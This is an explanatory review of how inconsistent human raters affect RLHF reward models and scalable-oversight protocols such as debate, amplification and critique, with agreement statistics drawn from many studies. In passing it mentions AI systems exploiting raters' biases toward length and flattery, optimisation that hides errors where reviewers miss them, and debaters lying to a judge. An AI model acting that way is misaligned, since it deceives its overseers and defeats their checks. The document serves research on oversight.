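# Inconsistent human raters in scalable oversight

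## Raters, agreement and the three families of oversight protocol

Developers of large language models rely on raters, people who score or compare the models' outputs. Typically, a rater reads two answers to the same request and says which is better. Developers collect thousands of these choices to train models and evaluate them. Raters frequently disagree with each other, and sometimes one rater answers the same question differently on different days. Meanwhile, AI systems have begun to do work that raters cannot check unaided. Researchers have responded with scalable oversight, a group of methods in which a weaker judge supervises a more capable system with help from AI. The outcome depends on the verdict of the judge, who may be a person or a model, so inconsistency remains a problem however much help the judge gets.

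### From comparisons to a reward

Preference data are records of which of two or more outputs a rater preferred. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI gathered them for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, and showed them between four and nine responses to each prompt, which they put in order of quality. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, all from one person in one sitting. (The team found these too strongly correlated to treat as separate data points.)

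*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce such answers to "A" or "B" before training, so "slightly better" and "far better" are recorded identically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports an early experiment with game-playing and simulated robots in which contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per answer. Contractors could also mark two clips as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. This rule is sensible, but it probably also discards some of the pairs people would have disagreed about.

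The next step turns comparisons into numbers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. Each response has a hidden score r, and

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the formula from a simpler one: give each item a positive strength p, let A win with probability p(A)/(p(A)+p(B)), and write each strength as e to the power r. Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding the same constant to both changes nothing. A reward model is a neural network that produces such a score for any output. Developers fit it to preference data by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the recorded pairs, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

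The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters' answers vary. When the gap between the two responses' scores is 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either one. The rater picks the better response 73% of the time at a gap of 1, 88% at a gap of 2 and 95% at a gap of 3. If the rater picks the better response with probability p, two independent answers to the same pair match with probability p² + (1−p)², which is 61% at a gap of 1 and 79% at a gap of 2. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts a fair amount of disagreement, and a reward model can learn from it.

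However, the formula has no term for who is answering. It therefore implies that one person answering twice agrees with themselves as often as two strangers agree with each other, and that every disagreement means the two responses are close in quality. Suppose 70 raters out of 100 prefer A. The fitted gap is ln(70/30), about 0.85, whether each of the 100 leaned mildly towards A or 70 were certain of A and 30 were certain of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that, when annotators' preferences differ, pairwise comparisons alone cannot recover how those preferences are distributed, and rankings of three or more responses are needed. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings, but their loss function splits them into pairs.

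Two further assumptions are doubtful. The first is that scores exist at all. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and this can happen when a different quality decides each comparison. The second is that the error rate falls towards zero as the gap between scores grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that their contractors answered at random, which caps the predicted probability of any preference at 95%. Later work has taken such corrections for noise much further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, seems about right in treating Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a messier process in which fatigue, ambiguity, expertise and disagreement about values also shape the labels.

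### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Computing it requires two people's answers to the same item, which many datasets lack. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how groups of annotators differ, could not use two well-known datasets, PRISM and HelpSteer2. PRISM assigns only one participant to each conversation, and HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores, with no record of which rater gave which score.

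Medicine has an older literature on the subject. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example that applies directly to scalable oversight. Two obstetricians, A and C, each classify the same 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal.

| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
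| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They agree on 6 + 11 = 17 recordings, an agreement rate of 85%. Some of that would happen by luck. A says "abnormal" 30% of the time and C 45% of the time, so if each assigned labels blindly at those rates they would both say "abnormal" on 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of recordings and both say "normal" on 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, which makes 52% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that could be achieved beyond chance:

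$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.69$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement. On this reading, the two obstetricians disagree 31% as often as they would by chance. With more than two raters, researchers usually average kappa over all pairs.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. Two raters who each flag a random 5% of a model's outputs as dangerous will agree on 90.5% of outputs and have a kappa of zero. When raters compare two responses, chance agreement is about a half and kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one, so the 72.6% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues reported among their contractors would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa measures accuracy, so the obstetricians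 could be wrong about all 17 of the recordings on which they agree.

### Four sources of unreliability

All three disagreements in the table run in the same direction, which neither summary figure shows. C marked as abnormal every recording that A did, plus three more. This looks more like a lower threshold for concern than carelessness. Telling the two apart properly requires both kinds of study that Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish, one in which the same observer reassesses the same cases and one in which different observers assess them.

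Random error is the easiest source of inconsistency to deal with. A tired rater clicks the wrong button or misses a sentence, and the next rater misses a different one. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that uses simulated raters, has two settings for random error. One ranges from random choice to perfect consistency, and the other is a fixed probability that the rater's answer flips. Errors like these tend to cancel in an average. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generating models, seven annotators agreed on 66.9% of comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a close relative of kappa) of 0.273, yet their pooled votes gave a stable ranking of six models. This doesn't prove that the disagreement was random, because seven people with fixed but different tastes could also produce a stable ranking.

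A rater's answers can also vary because the rater has no settled view to report. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift during and after labelling, and that they depend on context and on how the question is framed. In a repeat test, this looks the same as random error because the rater contradicts an earlier answer in both cases. Averaging away misclicks recovers the rater's opinion, but averaging unstable answers gives the mean over whatever framings the interface used. If every rater saw the same framing, averaging doesn't remove its influence.

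Asking the same raters again does not remove stable differences between them. One rater may value caution and another directness, or they may read the criteria differently, and each will give the same answer next week. Adding raters gives a better estimate of how opinion divides but does not settle which side is right. Instructions can also change which response a rater prefers. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a rater who followed instructions perfectly could prefer one response in the first phase and the other in the second.

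Shared error is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert adds a preference for long answers and for flattery. *B-Pref* includes a simulated rater that puts too much weight on the end of a clip, a mistake that ten such raters would all make.

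Raters agree more often when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²), and a majority vote of three such raters is right 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they agree on every question, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. Choosing between these groups by agreement rate or kappa would therefore favour the one with the less accurate majority vote. Shared mistakes also do more harm in training, because a language model can learn to exploit raters' preference for long answers but not a misclick. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that optimising AI systems for human approval concentrates the remaining errors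 among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Where the human verdict enters

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then decides which of them won, and one system's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that the best strategy is to tell the truth. If one debater recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that the passport will not arrive in time, and a judge who would never have thought of the passport can still weigh the point. The human judge makes one choice per debate, at the end. Because human time is expensive, Irving, Christiano and Amodei expect a model trained on human verdicts to judge most debates, which brings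 back the difficulties of reward models. Their mathematical treatment makes the judge a fixed function, which returns the same answer every time it receives the same debate. They worry about belief bias, the habit of grading an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and the first remedy they list is a majority vote among several judges. That would help where the judges start from different beliefs, but a belief that most of them hold would still win the vote.

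Decomposition splits a hard question into parts that people or models answer separately, and then recombines the answers. In factored cognition, a version that *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a close relative of debate, a person divides a task into subtasks small enough to solve in a manageable time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a training method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person poses a subquestion, gets an answer from the current AI system, poses another, and after a fixed number of rounds answers the original question. The system learns to reproduce that final answer, which makes it a better assistant, and the process repeats. The person uses judgement both in choosing each subquestion and in combining the subanswers, which usually involves values as well as facts. A second model learns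 to imitate these decisions to reduce the person's workload, so if several people supply them, it will learn some blend of their habits. In the experiments, a hard-coded algorithm took the person's place on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. As the paper acknowledges, these experiments do not show whether people can split up real tasks.

A critique is a written list of problems in an output, which a rater sees before or while judging it. Irving and colleagues placed critique one step below debate. People can demonstrate some tasks and can only judge others, but an answer may also contain a flaw too subtle for them to find, in which case a system that points out flaws would help. If another system answers the critique, and a third answers that, the result is a debate. Human judgment enters when the rater scores the output, as in ordinary preference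 collection, but the rater must also judge whether each alleged flaw is real. Two raters who see the same critique can still disagree about which problems are real and how much the real ones matter.

Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, first author of the debate proposal, write that current protocols assume a single human who can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask. On hard research questions, they expect experts to keep disagreeing about some subtasks. They still consider decomposition useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they leave open how often that holds. Even when a question is easier, raters can disagree on the answer. A debate may therefore end with a clear winner even though another judge would have picked the other side, and it is unclear what the protocol has established in that case.

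## How often raters agree in published preference data

Discussions of rater agreement usually cite one of two figures, 63% or 72.6%. The first comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowd workers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two responses or, in a second dataset, the more harmful one. The 63% is the rate at which Anthropic's own researchers agreed with these workers, not the rate at which workers agreed with each other. The sample was small, about 320 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it was a poor one because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. They also had not tried to maximise agreement. They picked workers for the quality and variety of their writing, and mostly let them decide what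 "helpful" meant.

The contractors who produced the training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (plus or minus 1.5). Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. This group agreed 77.3% of the time (plus or minus 1.3). One would expect the screened group to agree more, and the gap is probably too large to be chance. One possible reason is that the test selected for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different demographic groups, which doesn't necessarily make people agree.

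### Figures from 2019 to 2026

The oldest figures come from OpenAI's work on summaries and short continuations of text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and their hired labellers agreed on fewer than half of the items, but each person chose the best of several outputs, so chance agreement was also well below half. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used pairs of summaries and found agreement rates of 72% to 73% among labellers, among researchers and between the two groups.

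Expertise and time do not obviously raise the agreement rate. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare work from their own occupations, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed 70.8% of the time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a dataset in which physicians marked whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had exactly two physicians.

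Several smaller checks also measured how often raters agree. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) collected votes on chatbot answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. In *TaP* (2025), Jin, Shen and colleagues had three PhD students label 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) checked 5% of its 1,331 pairs of legal answers, or about 67. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked raters which of two arguments was more persuasive, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) asked them which of two replies was better in a conversation with a person with dementia.

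| Source | Year | Who was compared | Task | Options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | 2019 | Author and labeller | Text with a given sentiment; summaries | Best of several | 44% ± 5; 38% ± 5 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Two labellers | Summaries | 2 | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Two researchers | Summaries | 2 | 73% ± 4 |
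| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Researcher and crowd worker | Chat responses | 2 | About 63% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Two training labellers | Responses to varied requests | Ranking of 4 to 9 | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Two held-out labellers | Responses to varied requests | Ranking of 4 to 9 | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | 2023 | Two raters, mostly graduate students | Chatbot answers, first turn | 2 and a tie | 63%; 81% without ties |
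| Patwardhan and colleagues | 2025 | Two professionals | Work products | 2 and a tie | 70.8%, with half credit for some ties |
| Jin and colleagues | 2025 | Two PhD students | Answers in Chinese | 2 and a tie | 76.7% to 80.0% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 2026 | Physicians, usually two | Health answers against a criterion | Met or not met | About 77.5% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | 2026 | Two annotators, double-blind | Legal answers | 2 | Around 80% |
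| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 2026 | Two annotators | Persuasiveness of arguments | 2 | 56.0% |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 2026 | Three raters | Dementia-care replies | 3 labels | Kappa of 0.52 |

When raters choose between two options, most agreement rates fall between 70% and 80%. The clear exception is persuasiveness, where two raters agreed barely more often than chance. Many datasets have no agreement figure. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a survey, found that few rubric-based legal benchmarks report how much their human graders agree.

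### What a rate implies about accuracy

An agreement rate can be turned into an estimate of accuracy, given some strong assumptions. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, every rater finds it with the same probability p, and raters err independently. The agreement rate A then has the same formula as under the Bradley-Terry model, which can be solved for p:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

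At 73% agreement, p is about 0.84. At 63% it is about 0.755, and at 56% about 0.67. The equation has a second solution, 1 − p, in which raters are usually wrong, and we can't rule that out from agreement alone. Moving from 50% to 56% agreement raises p from 0.5 to 0.67, so a small measurement error in a low agreement rate becomes a large error in the estimated accuracy.

The assumption of equal accuracy is hard to defend for the Anthropic figure, because one group consisted of the researchers who designed the task. If the two groups have accuracies p and q, they agree at a rate of pq + (1−p)(1−q). An agreement rate of 63% then implies that the crowd workers were right about 66% of the time if the researchers were right 90% of the time, and 63% of the time if the researchers were always right. These estimates are too high if the two groups tended to make the same errors.

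### The same rate from easy and hard items

An accuracy of 84% follows only if every item is equally hard. Raters could also agree 73% of the time if the answer were obvious to all of them on 46% of items and each rater tossed a coin on the other 54%. Two raters would then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, and 46% + 27% = 73%. Each rater's accuracy would be 100% on the first group and 50% on the second, and not 84% on any item.

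The two readings imply different ceilings on how well a reward model can predict individual labels. If raters are 84% accurate throughout, a model that always picked the better response would match 84% of labels. If they choose at random on 54% of items, the best possible model would match only 73%. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Those models had nearly reached the ceiling if raters choose at random on 54% of items, but were more than ten points short of it if raters are 84% accurate throughout.

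More labels per item can separate the readings, but two or three are not enough. With two options, the share of items on which three raters all agree depends only on the pairwise rate, and it is 59.5% in both cases. With four raters the predictions come apart:

| Four raters' answers | 84% accurate on every item | Certain on 46%, coin toss on 54% |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 50% | 53% |
| Three against one | 39% | 27% |
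| Two against two | 11% | 20% |

A few hundred items with four independent labels each would be enough to tell these two extremes apart, but such data are scarce. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several answers into a single label. HelpSteer2 is a partial exception because a later update added its annotators' individual scores.

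*Learning to summarize from human feedback* indirectly tests whether raters disagree because they make errors at the same rate on every item or because they choose at random on some items. Using the most common answer of three labellers, instead of a single labeller's, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone were equally accurate on every item, 72% agreement would imply an accuracy of about 83%. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and agree with a researcher on 78% of items. If all the disagreement came from items on which everyone chose at random, agreement would have stayed at 72%, because the majority of three random answers is still random. The observed 77% is much closer to the first prediction and hard to reconcile with the second, although it comes from one subset of one dataset and an error of a few points either way would make the result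 less clear.

Raters cannot be equally accurate on every item either. In the same project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when one was a model's and the other a human-written reference. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, although part of this pattern is an arithmetic result of measuring quality with the same labels that defined disagreement. Most likely, items vary in difficulty, and raters do better than chance on many of the items they disagree about.

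In the summarisation project, researchers' agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed comparisons with each other. This suggests that many disputed items had an answer both people could accept. But their judgments were no longer independent after they talked, and one person may have given way to the other.

Even with four labels per item, distinguishing guessing from settled but opposite tastes requires testing the same people twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ran such a test with ten participants, who repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first said "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had said "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could lie anywhere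 from the high fifties to the high seventies. These participants matched their own earlier choices no more reliably than strangers match each other in most of the studies above. If their choices had reflected only settled tastes, the figure would have been near 100%. There is no equivalent figure for the physicians, because none of them graded the same case twice.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

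How ties are counted can change an agreement rate by almost 20 points. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, agreement was 63% when a tie counted as a third answer and 81% when only votes for a winner counted. Chance agreement was 33% and 50%, respectively. The rates are based on totals of 721 and 479. If those are pairs of votes, both raters chose the same response in about 388 pairs, both called a tie in 66, they chose opposite responses in 91, and only one called a tie in 176. Patwardhan and colleagues count a pair with only one tie vote as half an agreement, which would give a rate of about 75% for the same votes. Chance agreement would also rise, to 56%, if raters picked at random among three equally likely answers.

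Many teams also remove the comparisons on which people would disagree most. Bai and colleagues dropped preferences marked at the weakest strength their interface allowed, and the summarisation figures exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent. *Omni-Reward* (2025) discarded 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus, and reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with or working towards doctorates ranked research reports, discussed conflicts, and discarded the items they could not settle. A dataset built this way can be a good test for reward models, but its labels give little idea of how often people disagree about research reports.

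*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a strikingly high kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people rated each pair on a six-point scale. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. This kind of filtering can produce agreement even from random ratings. If five people each toss a coin, at least three coins always land on the same side, so keeping the three results that agree most always gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker in the real procedure because the scale is finer and some pairs had only three raters. The kappa is also weighted, so it penalises opposite preferences far less when they are slight than when they are strong. Wang and colleagues credit the high figure to the filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. The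 figure describes the released data, and agreement between raters before filtering must have been lower.

The choice of raters affects agreement less predictably, as the two groups of InstructGPT labellers showed. The three students in Jin and colleagues' check were all native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science. People with so much in common may agree more often than a mixed group would, without being more accurate.

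Agreement rates are also harder to compare when one answer is much more common than the other. The physicians' agreement rate was higher than the rate for summaries (77.5% against 73%), but their kappa was lower, at roughly 0.36 against 0.46. They marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgements, so they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance. Some studies don't report agreement rates. *FrontierFinance* (2026) instead reports a correlation of 0.986 between people grading financial work against a rubric. A correlation ignores any constant difference in strictness, so two graders would correlate perfectly even if one gave every piece of work ten points less than the other.

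Output similarity may be the factor that matters most for scalable oversight, because it changes as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted human choices less accurately when both responses were good. They suggest that better responses are harder to tell apart, that two good responses tend to be close in quality, and that their dataset had fewer good responses to learn from. The first two reasons apply to human raters as much as to the reward model. Agreement rates measured on 2022 chatbots may therefore overestimate how often raters would agree when comparing outputs from much stronger systems.

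## What the disagreement consists of

Suppose raters split evenly between two responses. Each of them may waver from one occasion to the next, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and the form allowed no other answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices cannot separate these cases, however many a developer collects. Two further kinds of data can. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference, and asking the same raters again shows how much of the disagreement is stable, because

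$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here D_different is how often two raters disagree, and D_same is how often one rater gives different answers when asked the same question twice. τ (tau) measures how much raters' settled leanings differ, from 0 when everyone leans the same way to 1 when they form two firm camps of equal size.

| Cause of an even split | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with an earlier answer | Raters who would abstain |
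|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The formula assumes that raters answer afresh the second time, so anyone who remembers and repeats their first answer will look more settled than they are. Consistent misreadings of the instructions also add to τ. Most studies of disagreement lack repeated answers, an option to abstain, or both, so their explanations rest partly on interpretation.

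### Ten causes in two datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, read the disputed items themselves. They obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters). After excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference, they found opposing preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 disputed pairs per dataset, and three of the researchers independently labelled 50 more pairs from each. The three often disagreed about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

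| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
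| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than rater error. They attribute over 75% of cases at least partly to factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear request.

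That conclusion goes further than the coding can support. The "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, which some raters miss or forgive, and no class covers careless rating. Zhang and colleagues also coded only the pairs on which raters disagreed. Almost any two responses differ in length, so to know how much length matters, one would need the same coding for pairs on which raters agreed. And since nobody rated a pair twice, raters who disagreed over length may have had stable preferences or might have chosen differently a week later.

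Their finding about reward models doesn't depend on the coding. A reward model that had learned which pairs divide people should give the two responses in such a pair similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this with AUROC, which here is the probability that the model's scores rank a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Chance is 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including two large public ones and versions trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's. Training a language model against them would therefore push it about as strongly towards a response that divides raters as towards one they all prefer. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response did better, at up to 0.65, but still missed many contested pairs.

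### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Raters also disagree on questions with higher stakes than length or format. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses by four language models to invented messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales, after spending 90 minutes practising on examples and discussing their differences. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists diverged most on responses concerning hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and least on those concerning ADHD, though the average deviation only ranged from about 0.6 of a point to 0.46.

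The lowest figure was for "boundaries", or how clearly a response acknowledges the limits of an AI system. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Of the 170 responses that Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave 163 a 2. Random error could not produce this pattern. In later interviews, Rater C explained that a response could earn a high grade only if it reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

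Jafari and colleagues trace the ratings to three clinical frameworks. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, Expert B whether it would lead the person to seek help, and Expert C whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. An average of their scores therefore matches no psychiatrist's view of good care. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because agreement would require at least one expert to give up a defensible standard.

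This seems right for the boundaries scale, but part of the disagreement there looks removable. The developer could ask raters whether the response says it comes from an AI, and A and C would probably give the same answer. The developer could then openly set a policy on whether every response must say this, instead of leaving it to an average of their ratings.

The evidence that the disagreement reflects whole clinical frameworks is weaker. The study had one psychiatrist per framework and no repeated ratings, so it cannot separate a clinical philosophy from a personal habit of using the scale. Jafari and colleagues also cite Rater C's harm scores (4.73 out of 5 for severity) as a sign of one strict outlook across all scales. But the rubric defines 5 as the best score, which would mean that C saw the least harm of the three. Different standards among raters can lower the intraclass correlation,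 but so can responses of similar quality, which four capable models may produce.

### The same rater on similar items

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should first ask whether raters have preferences at all. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often answered almost at random. An answer with no opinion behind it is called a non-attitude. A constructed preference is an opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so rewording the question can change it.

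Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of near-identical items scored by the same rater. One was PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses. The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms (36%).

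Both counts include differences that a careful rater might well produce. In 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompt was the same but the responses differed. The PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of these Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request more harmful than the other. About 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they expected. Their stricter count includes only large differences between equivalent requests and clear differences in the wrong direction, and it comes to 78 of 673, or 11.6%.

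The PRISM rate is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The average difference across all 683 pairs was 23.7 points. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15, the others must have differed by more than 58 on average, yet those in which the prompt, response and model were all identical differed by only 35. A robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gives a rate of about 55%. It is probably safest not to rely on either figure.

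There were 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores by one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
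| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be good | 63 and 85 |

The categories depend heavily on what the researchers found plausible. They classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another. But a rater who moved the slider carelessly would have produced the same data, and one who was scoring the conversation around the greeting might have too. The sample is also small, and three of its pairs come from just three scores for "Hello". It includes only pairs with a gap of at least 15 points, so it cannot show how often people gave identical items the same score.

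Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the charge that raters were careless by pointing out that inconsistencies persisted among those who passed attention checks. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record what raters read and found that those who read less of a response did not disagree more, which offers some indirect support. Neither finding rules out carelessness, because a greeting takes almost no time to read and an attentive person can be careless about a score that seems not to matter.

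The PluriHarms comparisons give better evidence that wording matters. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first wording averaged 80 across all raters and the second 65, so much of this effect is shared between raters. On the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' score differences exceeded 30 points.

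They also found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. They conclude that inconsistency makes the overall verdict more permissive rather than averaging out. But they use "consistent" differently here, to mean that a rater's scores varied little within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random sets of the same person's scores. Li and colleagues deliberately included mild and severe requests, so a rater who judged by severity would count as less consistent than one who gave every request on a theme the same mark.

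Finally, Ghafouri and colleagues report that in simulated panels of five, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. A breakdown in their appendix suggests a smaller effect. The verdict flipped on 17 of the 150 requests when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so removing the inconsistent raters seems to account for about 11%. Some verdicts would probably flip after any halving of the pool, and Li and colleagues had aimed for 84% of their requests to fall in the middle of the harm range, where a few points can change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether it would be any better.

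### Noise, difference or no preference

Li and colleagues interpret the same PluriHarms ratings differently, as showing that people hold different and legitimate views about harm. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. However, raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed traits to interact, while features of the requests explained 27%. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. Without repeated ratings of the same requests, neither team can tell how much of the unexplained variation is stable.

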